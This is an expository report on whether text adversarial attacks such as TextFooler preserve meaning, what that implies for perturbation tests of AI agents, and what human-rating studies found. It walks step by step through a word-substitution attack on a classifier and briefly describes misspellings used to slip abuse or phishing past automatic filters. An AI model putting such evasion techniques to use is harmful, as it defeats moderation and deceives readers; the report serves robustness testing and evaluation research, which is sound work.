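# Meaning preservation in text adversarial attacks and what it implies for perturbation tests of AI agents

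## Background: testing a system by changing its input

A perturbation test changes a computer system's input in a way that should not affect the result, then checks whether the result changes. For example, a program might sort customers' messages into complaints and thanks. A tester replaces one neutral word in a complaint with another and runs the program again. If the program now classifies the complaint as thanks, it fails the test. Between 2018 and 2021, many researchers tested language models this way, often by replacing words with synonyms, but people who compared the original and altered texts often judged that the meaning had changed. Testers now apply the method to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks, such as changing a flight booking, by operating other software.

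The method comes from software engineering, where testers often can't check a program's output directly because nobody knows the right output. In 1998 T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed comparing a program's outputs with each other instead, under the name metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) illustrates this with squaring. A tester may not know the square of a long number, but does know that the number and its negative have the same square, so a program that returns two different squares has a bug. More generally, if a certain relation holds between two inputs, a certain relation must hold between their outputs. For language software, one of the simplest such rules is that paraphrasing the input should not change the output. The method is appealing largely because it saves labor, since a tester writes the rule once and a computer generates any number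 of test cases from it, with no need to label them by hand.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gave language researchers a standard version of this method, the invariance test. The tester changes the input in ways that preserve the label (the right answer in a classification task) and expects the model's prediction to stay the same. For example, a model that predicts whether a tweet to an airline is friendly should give the same answer when the desired destination changes from Cuba to Canada, or when "thanks" is misspelled as "thakns".

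Let f(x) be the system's result on an input x, and c(x) the correct result. The tester starts from a case that the system gets right, so f(x) = c(x), then changes the input to x′ and observes that f(x′) differs from f(x). To conclude that f(x′) is wrong, the tester must also assume that the change did not alter the correct result, so c(x′) = c(x). This is the invariance assumption. In the squares example, it follows from algebra. In the Cuba and Canada example, hardly anyone would dispute it. When a program has reworded the input, the assumption is a claim about language, and it can be false. It fails if the correct answer has changed, become unclear or become unreachable. Such a test case is an invalid item, and a failure on it does not show that the system is fragile.

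These attacks began with image classifiers. Early work altered pixels so slightly that people could not see the difference, yet the classifiers still erred. An attacker can cap the change to every pixel at a tiny amount, so it was fairly safe to assume that the altered image still showed the same thing. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) surveys how researchers applied the idea to text and why it did not transfer directly. Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot cap the change to each one in the same way. Readers notice each altered word, and removing a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

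### A word-substitution attack, step by step

A word-substitution attack is a program that replaces words with supposed synonyms until a model gives a wrong answer. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a widely used attack of this kind. Its main target was BERT, a 2018 language model that is now of historical interest. TextFooler submits texts to the model and uses only the predicted labels and confidence scores, so it needs no access to the model's internals.

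*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the TextFooler attack on a short film review, "Perfect performance by the actor". A classifier built on BERT rates the review positive with 99% confidence.

1. It ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn, submits what is left, and records how far the score for the correct label falls. If a deletion is enough to flip the prediction, it adds the rise in the other label's score. It then sets aside function words, here "by" and "the". "Perfect" presumably comes out on top, since it carries the praise.

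2. It proposes replacements for the top word. For this it uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that related words lie close together; Jin and colleagues chose a set that other researchers had tuned for finding synonyms. TextFooler takes up to 50 of the nearest words, provided that their similarity to the original (the cosine of the angle between the two lists) is above 0.7. "Spotless" is one of the candidates for "Perfect".

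3. It filters the candidates by constraints, automatic rules that a perturbed text must pass. The new word must be the same part of speech as the old one. The whole sentence must also stay close to the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers which a program can compare. (In the paper's prose the comparison is with the original sentence, in its pseudocode with the sentence as altered so far. For a single substitution the two coincide.)

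4. It submits the surviving versions to the classifier. "Spotless performance by the actor" comes back negative with 100% confidence, and the attack stops. Had several candidates flipped the prediction, TextFooler would have kept the one with the highest sentence similarity. When none does, it keeps the word that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word in the ranking, until the prediction flips or the words run out.

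Jin and colleagues ran this procedure on random samples of 1,000 test texts. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of cases the model originally got right that it gets wrong after the attack changes the text.

Few readers would object to "spotless", but none of the four steps involves asking one. Jin and colleagues require that people classify the altered text as before, judge its meaning to be the same, and find it natural and grammatical. These requirements depend on human judgement, whereas the formal condition that the program enforces is that the prediction changes and a computed similarity score stays above a threshold. Jin and colleagues also had human judges check samples of the output, but only after the attack had finished, so those judgements did not affect the choice of words.

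Their discussion of errors includes a case where the gap matters. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running". If the attack changes "kid" to "girl" in the first of these, the sentence no longer follows, since the kid may be a boy, and a model is right to change its answer.

The search makes such cases more likely than they would be by chance. TextFooler looks for substitutions that flip the prediction, and a substitution that changes the correct answer should flip a good classifier's prediction too.

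### Misspellings and paraphrases

Morris and colleagues describe every attack of this family as having four parts: a goal (here, a wrong label), a transformation that produces altered texts, constraints that reject some of them, and a search method that picks among the rest. Misspelling and paraphrase attacks can share TextFooler's goal, but they use different transformations and so can lose meaning in different ways.

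*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) studies an attack that misspells words by adding, dropping or swapping characters, or by replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key. Morris and colleagues list its constraints as a minimum word length and a limit on how many words it may alter. It has no similarity check because it relies on readers to recover the intended word. They usually can, but not when the misspelling produces a different word, as when swapping two letters turns "sacred" into "scared".

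A paraphrase attack rewrites the whole sentence. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018) presents a model that largely keeps the vocabulary and changes the syntax, which it learned from sentences machine-translated into another language and back. With this kind of rewrite, a poor synonym is less of a concern than a change in who does what to whom. Test questions from Ribeiro and colleagues show the difference. "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" mean the same thing, but "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" do not, even though both rewrites switch from active to passive.

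### An agent changes a booking

Researchers and companies have no agreed definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that stresses a language model's control over its own process and use of tools. In this report, an agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their outputs. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as a flight search, and a tool output is the text or data it returns.

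Researchers often test agents on customer service tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small airline with 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 13 tools, six of which can alter the database. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent never sees. In *When Should an Agent Refresh?*, Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026) ran their agents on the retail, airline and telecom tasks from the benchmark's successor.

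One reservation in the original database is for a business-class trip from Dallas to Los Angeles on 22 May 2024, returning on 26 May, with five bags. Suppose the customer writes, "Please move my flight home to 27 May and keep my bags." The agent calls a tool to look up the reservation, which returns the flights, cabin, passengers and baggage. It then calls the flight search for 27 May and gets back departure times, free seats and prices for each cabin. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor benchmark, requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before it updates the database. Once the customer agrees, the agent calls the tool that changes the reservation.

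Yao and colleagues score such a task by its end state. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one a correct agent would have left, and checks that the agent told the customer any figures the task calls for. The agent may therefore phrase its questions as it likes and look things up in any order.

A tester can interfere with this task in several places. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between rewordings of the instruction, changes to the format of the environment, and faults.

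Of the input changes used to test agents, rewording is the most similar to the text attacks. Rabanser and colleagues give "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as an example. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) lists synonyms, reordered conditions, irrelevant additions, corrections halfway through and relative dates. Relative dates can easily violate the invariance assumption. A program might reword the customer's request to move the flight home to 27 May 2024, a Monday, as "move my flight home to Monday". But the airline policy gives the current date as 15 May, so "Monday" would ordinarily mean the 20th, two days before the trip begins. A sensible agent would ask which Monday the customer meant, and a test that counts the question as a failure would penalise the agent for a fault in the test item.

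Format changes leave the customer's words as they are. For example, the flight search might return its fields in a different order or write dates differently. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes a version that changes only the names of the tools. Software shows the agent new names and translates them back before each call reaches the environment, so the goals and the workings of the environment stay exactly the same. This guarantees that the correct end state is also the same, which rewording the customer's request cannot do. However, replacing a name such as "search_direct_flight" with an arbitrary one removes information about what the tool is for.

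Faults are interruptions, such as a search that times out or a reply that arrives with half its contents missing. The agent can try again after a timeout. But Gupta's list also includes a hard rate limit, with a suspended account given as the real-life cause, and retrying does not clear it. If the limit blocks the only tool that can rewrite the reservation, no agent can complete the change.

Gupta states the assumption formally for agents. A task consists of a description, a starting state, a set of tools and a verifier that passes or fails the final state. If the description is reworded, the verifier should normally give the same verdict as it did for the original. This requires an entire end state to stay fixed, whereas the text attacks required only a fixed label. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly defines an agent as invariant if its answer to a problem is equivalent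 to its answer to the transformed problem. Both are conditions on the agent's behaviour, but a violation counts against the agent only if the transformation left the task unchanged, and a definition cannot guarantee that for any particular rewording.

Establishing that a task has only one correct outcome takes work, as the construction of τ-bench shows. Yao and colleagues wanted each customer script to allow only one correct final database. If a script left out the preferred payment method, the simulated customer might name a different card on each run, which would change the final database. So they wrote a script, let an agent attempt the task, read what had happened, revised the script and repeated this until they saw no ambiguity left. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected those that the agent rarely or never solved. These checks cover only the original wording. If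 a program then turns one task into ten rewordings, each would need the same checks, and doing them would take much of the effort that perturbation tests are meant to save.

Comparing the two wordings is also not always enough to tell whether they have the same correct answer. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the customer wants the cheapest flight from New York to Seattle that leaves no earlier than 11:00. Asking for a flight that is "not in the morning" is slightly different, but it leads to the same booking in this database because the only later departures are at 18:00 and 19:00. If the database also had a cheaper flight at 11:30, the two wordings would have different correct answers.

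## Same meaning, same correct answer, good grammar and natural wording

"No earlier than 11:00" and "not in the morning" mean different things, but they lead to the same booking in that airline's database. Whether two texts mean the same thing is therefore a separate question from whether they have the same correct answer. Text attacks also raised the questions of whether the altered text is grammatical and whether it reads like something a person would write.

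An altered text preserves meaning if competent readers judge that it means the same as the original. It preserves the correct answer if the invariance assumption holds, which depends on the task as well as the two texts. A text is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language, and natural to the extent that it reads like something a person would write. Readers can judge grammar and naturalness without seeing the original.

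### Four constraints, shown on a line of Shakespeare

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) proposes a common definition of a successful attack, in which the altered text must achieve the attacker's goal and pass every constraint the attacker has chosen. The paper sorts these constraints into four kinds and illustrates them with the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

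- **Semantics:** the meaning must stay the same. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" fails.
- **Grammaticality:** the change must not make the grammar worse. "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" fails, although nobody would misunderstand it.
- **Overlap:** the two texts must share most of their characters. "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" fails, although a patient reader can recover the line.
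- **Non-suspicion:** the text must not look altered. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning and is grammatical, but Shakespeare never used "gonna", which was first recorded in 1806.

Overlap is the easiest of these to compute, but it is a poor guide to meaning. For example, changing only four letters turns "summer's" into "winter's".

The scheme has no separate constraint for the correct answer. Morris and colleagues rely on semantics to protect it, since the correct output normally stays the same if the meaning does. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) instead uses four criteria: the text should fool the classifier, be similar to the original, be fluent and keep its original label. It lists the label separately because similarity protects the label in images but not in text. For example, a review in which "good" has been changed to "tolerable"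 looks much like the original, but may no longer be favourable.

### Where the notions come apart

Morris and colleagues give an example in which a change preserves the meaning of a text but can alter the correct answer. If the task is to classify passages as Modern or Early Modern English, replacing "why" with its synonym "wherefore" can change the correct label.

The opposite also happens, probably more often. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives a review saying that a film may please people who love movies full of pop songs, but that young science fiction fans will walk out in disgust. A program changed "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old". The review now makes different claims about different people, but it is still negative, and the classifier still labeled it negative with 97% confidence. The item is therefore a valid test of sentiment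 classification, but it would be an invalid test of a system that answers questions about who will dislike the film.

In another of Morris's examples, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence is "Two bearded men sit side by side." The program changed the second from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier switched from "follows" to "contradicts". The new answer is correct for the new pair, but an attack that relied on its similarity score would have counted it as an error.

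A tester can therefore change more of a text without changing the correct answer when that answer depends on very little of the text's meaning, as a sentiment label does. Xu and colleagues point out that replacing one number with another can defeat a system that has to find the year of an event in a passage. The same replacement would rarely affect the sentiment of a review. They conclude that people have to judge whether the label is still correct, while programs can at least estimate similarity and fluency.

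Grammar and naturalness can fail separately too. TextFooler turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick", which is ungrammatical. It turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical and still recognisable as praise, but hardly anyone would write it. In a third film review from the same set, it turned "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which is grammatical but loses the original meaning. The classifier's verdict on that review changed from positive to negative, which is hard to call a mistake because the new text no longer praises the film.

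A text with errors can still look natural, because people make errors. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, compare two alterations of a review that begins "graced with the kind of social texture". One attack dropped a letter from the first word, leaving "gaced", which a reader would probably take for a typo. TextFooler produced "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which looks far more suspicious even though every word is spelled correctly. Tonni and colleagues argue that suspicion is a matter of degree, whereas earlier studies had asked readers only for a yes or no.

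### Scoring both sides of a translation

A change in meaning is most likely to change the correct output in translation, because that output depends on nearly everything in the input. Translation also has no short list of labels, so an attacker cannot measure success simply by counting wrong ones. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes that an adversarial example should preserve meaning in the source text and destroy it in the translation.

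They use the sentence "he's very adversarial" to explain why both the input and the output must be scored. If an attack changes it to "he's very friendly", the new translation will differ greatly from the reference translation of the original. A score based only on the output would count the attack as a success, even though a perfect translator would produce the same difference.

Their measure works as follows. Let s be the similarity between the original and the altered source text, from 0 to 1. Let t be the similarity between the reference translation and the model's translation of the original, and t′ the similarity between that same reference and the model's translation of the altered text. The relative loss on the output side is

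d = (t − t′) / t, or 0 if t′ is at least as high as t.

Dividing by t makes languages comparable. French is relatively easy to translate into English, so t starts high and has further to fall. The attack's success is then

S = s + d,

and the attack counts as successful if S is above 1. This is the same as requiring d > 1 − s, so the output must have lost more than the input.

In one example from Michel and colleagues, an attack misspelled three words of a French sentence, which kept a source similarity of 0.81. The model's translation went from a clumsy English sentence to "de plus.", a relative loss of 0.84, so S was 1.65. In another example, the attack swapped letters in "C'était en Juillet 1969" to give "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969". The source similarity was 0.54 and the output loss was 0, so the attack counted as a failure. But the translation changed from "This was in July 1969." to "This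 is. in 1969.", losing the month, and a French reader would easily understand the misspelled sentence. Both the similarity and the loss were computed with an automatic measure that counts shared runs of characters. The definition doesn't depend on that measure, and Michel and colleagues also provide a scale for human raters, from 0 (a completely different meaning or a meaningless sentence) to 5 (essentially the same meaning in two well-formed sentences).

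Even with perfect similarity scores, the sum has a weakness, because a large loss in the output can make up for a loss in the input. If s is 0.5 and d is 0.7, S is 1.2 and the attack counts as successful, although half the source meaning may have been lost and part of the change in the output was correct. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting s and d separately and using S only when a single number is needed.

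They suggest that the measure could extend to classification with a different threshold. The threshold would have to change because d is 1 when a label goes from right to wrong, so S is above 1 whenever the texts have any similarity. A higher threshold would amount to a minimum value of s, the kind of similarity constraint that TextFooler already used.

### Must a test text look natural?

Researchers who moved from image attacks to text attacks often kept the requirement that a change be imperceptible, although readers can see which words differ. Tonni and colleagues distinguish imperceptibility from non-suspicion, which requires only that someone who reads the altered text without the original does not suspect tampering.

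In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) question whether security tests need good grammar or natural wording. They give the example of someone who wants to post abuse on a site with an automatic filter. The message has to get past the filter and still convey the insult. Writing "foo lish" for "foolish" may do both, and it doesn't matter that every reader can see the trick. Morris and colleagues describe a similar case. People who download an illegal PDF know that someone has altered it to evade detection, and don't mind as long as they can read it.

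Chen and colleagues trace the problem to most papers mixing up four uses of adversarial texts: exposing security holes, measuring robustness to varied input, explaining a model's decisions and providing extra training data. For security, they rank fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and needing few attempts above small edits and good wording.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) argues for naturalness in attacks on systems whose output people go on to read. It requires adversarial text to be valid, meaning that people give it the same class label as the original, and natural, meaning that people take it for human writing. A fake news story that refers to "Donald Hobo" or a phishing email in strange English may get past a detector, but it will not mislead many readers.

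The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the use and the threat, and they make an exception for attacks on systems that involve no people. Both groups insist that the harmful meaning survive. Whether the text must also read naturally depends on whether the attacker needs to deceive the reader, as someone sending a phishing email does but someone sending abuse does not.

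Good grammar may be a poor measure of naturalness, even where naturalness matters. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers were no more suspicious of texts in which they saw grammar errors, but this finding is doubtful. Their questionnaire asked whether a text respected grammar rules. If the "yes" and "no" in their results answer that question, readers suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical and only 44.6% of those they found grammatical, which contradicts the reported finding.

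Robustness tests for ordinary use need naturalness because they should resemble what users send, including typing errors, not because anyone is trying to deceive a reader. "Gargantuan character interaction" is a valid item, since the review is still favourable and a classifier that calls it negative has made a real mistake. But that mistake is weak evidence of how the classifier will do on reviews that people write.

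| Purpose of the test | What the altered text must keep | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate errors on ordinary users' wording | The correct answer, and a resemblance to what users write | Exact meaning, perfect grammar |
| Find out whether abuse gets past a filter | The abusive meaning | Grammar, naturalness, closeness to the original |
| Find out whether phishing gets past a filter and its reader | The deceptive message, and naturalness | Closeness to the original |
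| Test a translation system | The full meaning | Correct spelling, if readers can still recover the words |
| Add altered texts to training data | The correct label, and good wording | Details that do not affect the label |

### When two agent tasks are equivalent

Gupta notes that a change to an agent's instructions has to preserve the task itself rather than a label. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* similarly defines a transformation as preserving a problem if every correct solution to the original is also correct for the new version, and the reverse. Both directions matter. If a tester changes "a flight on 27 May" to "a morning flight on 27 May", every solution to the new request also solves the old one, but an agent that books an evening flight has solved only the old one.

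A test can easily depart from such a definition, as one of the paper's own transformations shows. It adds contrasts with other scenarios or with common misconceptions. The abstract lists it among eight transformations that preserve meaning, but the methods section says that it does not strictly do so. It lowered scores in every model family, by up to 0.45. Those drops cannot count as failures of invariance without a check that the correct solutions stayed the same.

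The definition also covers only solutions, whereas an agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. For a flight booking, Gupta's verifier checks that the reservation is confirmed and that the passenger is the right one. An agent that booked without the customer's consent, or opened another customer's records on the way, would leave the same reservation behind. A fuller definition therefore needs rules about conduct. An altered task is equivalent to the original if:

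1. it has the same acceptable end states, including anything the agent must tell the user;
2. it has the same prohibitions and permissions, including which actions need the user's consent;
3. the agent still has, or can obtain, enough information to reach one of those end states by permitted means.

The end states and the rules of conduct serve the same purpose for an agent as the correct label does for a classifier. The information requirement means that the task must be solvable. This matters more for agents than for most text classifiers, because an agent usually starts without all the facts it needs and has to look them up or ask.

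The definition doesn't require the meaning to stay the same, for the same reason as in the "wherefore" example. Suppose a customer asks for a support ticket titled "Screen flickers". Changing the title to "Screen flashes" keeps roughly the same meaning, but the agent now has to create a different ticket.

Relative dates are a harder case. Gupta's list of changes includes replacing "2024-01-15" with "tomorrow". On 14 January the two requests have the same end state, and they are equivalent if the agent can get the date from its policy or a tool. If it can't, it has to ask, and the task is solvable only if the simulated customer can answer. If a tool reads the computer's real clock, the meaning of "tomorrow" changes with the day the test is run, while the verifier still checks for 15 January.

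Shortening a request can remove a rule without changing the end state. For example, "Move my flight home to 27 May, but check with me before you change anything" might be shortened by cutting everything after the comma. If the customer would have agreed anyway, the final database is the same, and a verifier that checks only the database cannot distinguish the two tasks. The tasks still differ unless another instruction requires the agent to get consent. The airline benchmark's policy requires it, so the two requests are equivalent there. In a shop without such a policy they are not, and a tester who applied the original rule would penalise the agent for breaking an instruction it never received. The tester therefore has to compare the full sets of instructions, including the policy, rather than the two requests alone.

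Corrections are the most awkward, because equivalence can depend on what the agent has already done. "Move my flight home to 28 May. Sorry, I meant the 27th" has the same end state as a plain request for the 27th if both sentences arrive together. But if the customer confirms the 28th and sends the second sentence only after the agent has changed the reservation, the agent has to change it again, and there may be a second fee or no seats left on the 27th. A slower agent that was still looking up flights would not have this problem, so the same script gives the two agents different tasks. The tester can prevent this by sending the correction before the agent makes any change to the database.

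## What people said when asked whether the meaning had survived

Most researchers who published text attacks had a few people judge the altered texts, and generally reported that the meaning had survived. Other researchers later asked more readers different questions and reported that it often had not. The attacked models are outdated, but the readers judged the texts, not the models, so their answers still show what kind of test items these attacks produce.

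### The attack builders' own checks

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced the genetic attack, which keeps a pool of altered texts and repeatedly combines and changes the most promising ones. Twenty volunteers labelled 100 altered film reviews as positive or negative, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. The volunteers also rated how much 100 altered reviews differed from the originals, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average rating was 2.23, only slightly below the scale's midpoint of 2.5, though Alzantot and colleagues took it to mean that the difference was small.

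To evaluate TextFooler, Jin and colleagues sampled 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered sentence pairs, and had two native English speakers judge each set. The sentence pairs came from the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The judges gave the original and altered versions the same label in 92% of the reviews and 85% of the pairs. They also marked each altered text as similar (scored 1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0) to the original, which gave averages of 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the pairs. The judges were rating similarity, though the paper presents this as a test of whether the altered text keeps the original's meaning.

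Several later attack papers used much the same method. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) reports similarity scores of 0.92 for film reviews and 0.88 for sentence pairs, with three judges per text. *LimeAttack* (2023) reports 4.5 out of 5, with two judges per text. For *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) and *BAE* (2020), three people labeled the sentiment of each text and rated how natural it was, but they were not asked about meaning.

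Most of the human evaluations were small. Of the 15 papers Dyrmishi and colleagues list as introducing attacks, three had no human evaluation and eight used between two and six people.

Some of the builders' own results were less favorable, especially when readers had to label the text themselves. In *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), readers labeled only 70% of the altered sentence pairs correctly. *AdvExpander* (2020), which proposes a rival attack, also checked TextFooler on a task where readers decide whether two questions ask the same thing. The readers' majority answer was correct for 85.0% of the original pairs and 71.5% of TextFooler's versions. The paper attributes the drop mostly to poor synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". A rival has a reason to make TextFooler look bad, but the same check found a smaller drop for film reviews, from 88.0% to 84.0%.

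### Asking about meaning instead of similarity

Morris and colleagues argued that asking people how similar two passages are does not measure whether the meaning survived. They took 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset, and hired ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge each pair of passages. The workers saw the passages side by side in random order, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

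Morris and colleagues proposed counting a text as preserving meaning if its average rating is at least 4, which means "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70.

TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to the middle of the scale, so the workers were on the whole unsure about them. This does not mean they thought most of the texts said something different. The average also does not show what share of the texts were bad, since a mix of excellent and terrible substitutions could produce the same average as uniformly doubtful ones. The workers disagreed with each other too, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

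People probably give higher ratings when asked about similarity than when asked about meaning, because two texts can share a topic and most of their words without meaning the same thing. For example, TextFooler changed "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue" to "a story pompous enough to leave the screen sizzling with plots". Only two of the review's thirteen words changed, so a reader could reasonably call the versions similar, but "pompous" turns praise into criticism. A reader asked whether the changes preserve the meaning would focus on those two words.

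The effect is probably stronger in long texts. Some film reviews run to hundreds of words, and a reader comparing two versions may not notice every change if the changes aren't highlighted.

Mechanical Turk offers a ready-made form for rating "semantic similarity", and Morris and colleagues warn that it favors synonym attacks. However, they don't report ratings of the same texts with both that form's question and their own, so the size of the effect is unknown. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), short film reviews altered by TextFooler scored 0.91 with Jin and colleagues' question and about 0.59 with Morris and colleagues'. But the two groups also attacked different classifiers, hired different kinds of judges and offered different numbers of answer options.

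### From single substitutions to whole texts

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people about one substitution at a time in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. Two of the group, Meng and Wattenhofer, had previously built an attack of this kind. Their 2020 paper, *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, reported success rates of up to 99% and said that people found the altered texts hard to recognise.

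The 2021 study covered four attacks on BERT. TextFooler takes replacements from word embeddings, and PWWS takes them from WordNet, a database of synonyms. BERT-Attack and BAE use words a language model predicts for that position in the text. For each attack, Mechanical Turk workers rated 100 word pairs without context and another 100 substitutions, each shown in an 11-word text fragment. For the fragments, they rated their agreement with the statement "In general, the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Ten people rated each word pair, and five rated each fragment.

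People can misunderstand even an explicit question about meaning. Hauser and colleagues included some control pairs with obvious answers to catch careless workers. In a first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning. The researchers then added a note explaining that two words can both fit a sentence without meaning the same thing, and rejected workers who gave strange answers to the control pairs.

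With context, TextFooler's substitutions received an average rating of 3.47, PWWS's 2.70, BERT-Attack's 2.55 and BAE's 1.85. Without context, PWWS scored 3.83, almost the same as TextFooler. PWWS's rating probably fell because WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and the attack often picked one for the wrong sense. Jin and colleagues describe a similar error by TextFooler, which changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Show" can mean "testify to", but it has a different sense in this sentence.

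The PWWS result also contrasts sharply with the one in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*. The attack in that paper drew its replacements from the same source of words as PWWS, but judges gave its altered texts 0.92 out of 1 for similarity to the originals.

Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues had to estimate how many whole texts were acceptable. They counted a substitution as valid if its average rating reached a threshold, and a text as valid only if every substitution in it was valid. Let q be the share of valid substitutions, and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words. If the substitutions are independent, a text with i of them is valid with probability q multiplied by itself i times. Adding up over all possible numbers of changes gives

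P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) qⁱ.

With a threshold of 5 ("somewhat agree"), the probability q that a single TextFooler substitution is valid is 0.24. A text with two substitutions then has a 5.8% chance of being valid (0.24²), and a text with three has a 1.4% chance (0.24³). Across texts with any number of substitutions, Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid, slightly fewer of PWWS's, under 2% of BERT-Attack's and around 1% of BAE's. Their claim that 96% to 99% of attacks do not preserve meaning is based on these estimates.

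The result depends heavily on the number of words changed. In Yelp business reviews, one of the two datasets, TextFooler replaced 16% of the words on average, or about seven words in a typical review. With seven substitutions, the formula predicts that only about one text in 22,000 will be valid. Nearly all the valid texts must therefore come from the minority with only one or two changes.

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the substitutions are not independent, since each one affects the next. They still expect their estimate of the share of valid attacks to be too high, partly because a reader who sees several changes at once is less likely to accept them all. However, good substitutions may cluster, because some texts contain several words with close synonyms and others contain none. In the most extreme case, 24% of the texts would have only good substitutions and the rest only bad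 ones, so 24% of the attacks would be valid however many words they changed. The valid share cannot exceed 24% if the quality of substitutions does not depend on their number. The true figure for TextFooler could therefore be several times the published 4%, but most of its attacks would still be invalid.

They also argue that most of the attacks use the most similar word available for the last substitution, which makes it milder than the others. When a text has only one change, that change is the last substitution, so using the average q for these texts makes the estimate too pessimistic. These texts contribute heavily to the total.

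The result also depends on the threshold, since a substitution with an average rating of 4.9 fails and a single failure rules out the whole text. Nobody in the study read a whole altered text or said what its correct label was. Hauser and colleagues estimated the share of attacks that contain at least one substitution readers did not clearly accept. A review can lose some of its meaning and still be plainly favourable, so the share of items whose correct answer changed or became unclear should be smaller than that estimate.

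### Asking readers for the label

To check the correct answer directly, Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 adults to label texts as positive or negative. They recruited 200 of the participants through the paid survey site Prolific. The texts came from three collections of reviews and were up to 50 words long. Each participant labeled five original texts and five altered by attacks, without seeing two versions of the same text. The study covered nine attacks.

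Participants' labels matched the dataset's for 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would classify 28.14% of the altered texts differently from the originals. But participants also disagreed with the dataset on 11.22% of the originals, because some reviews are mixed and some labels are questionable. An attack that changed nothing would have produced about that much disagreement. The altered texts drew about 17 percentage points more disagreement than the originals (28.14 − 11.22).

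The share of invalid items is probably larger than this excess. If the bad changes reversed what readers thought of a review, about 22% of the items would have to be bad to produce a 17-point drop. If the changes made the review so unclear that readers guessed, about 44% would have to be bad. The study does not separate these cases, but both kinds of item would be invalid.

In another part of the questionnaire, participants saw four altered texts beside their originals and answered "Does the adversarial text preserve the meaning of the original text?" The options were no (1), somehow (2), almost (3) and yes (4). The average was 2.11. The results varied widely between attacks:

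| Attack | Labels that matched | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 |

Readers would match about half the labels by guessing, so they could tell little about the original label from BAE's and CLARE's texts. For the top four attacks, the difference in label agreement from the original texts was not statistically significant. TextFooler's texts lost only about three points in label agreement, even though readers rated their meaning between "somehow" and "almost" preserved. The Kuleshov attack's texts kept the label just as well but were rated lower for meaning.

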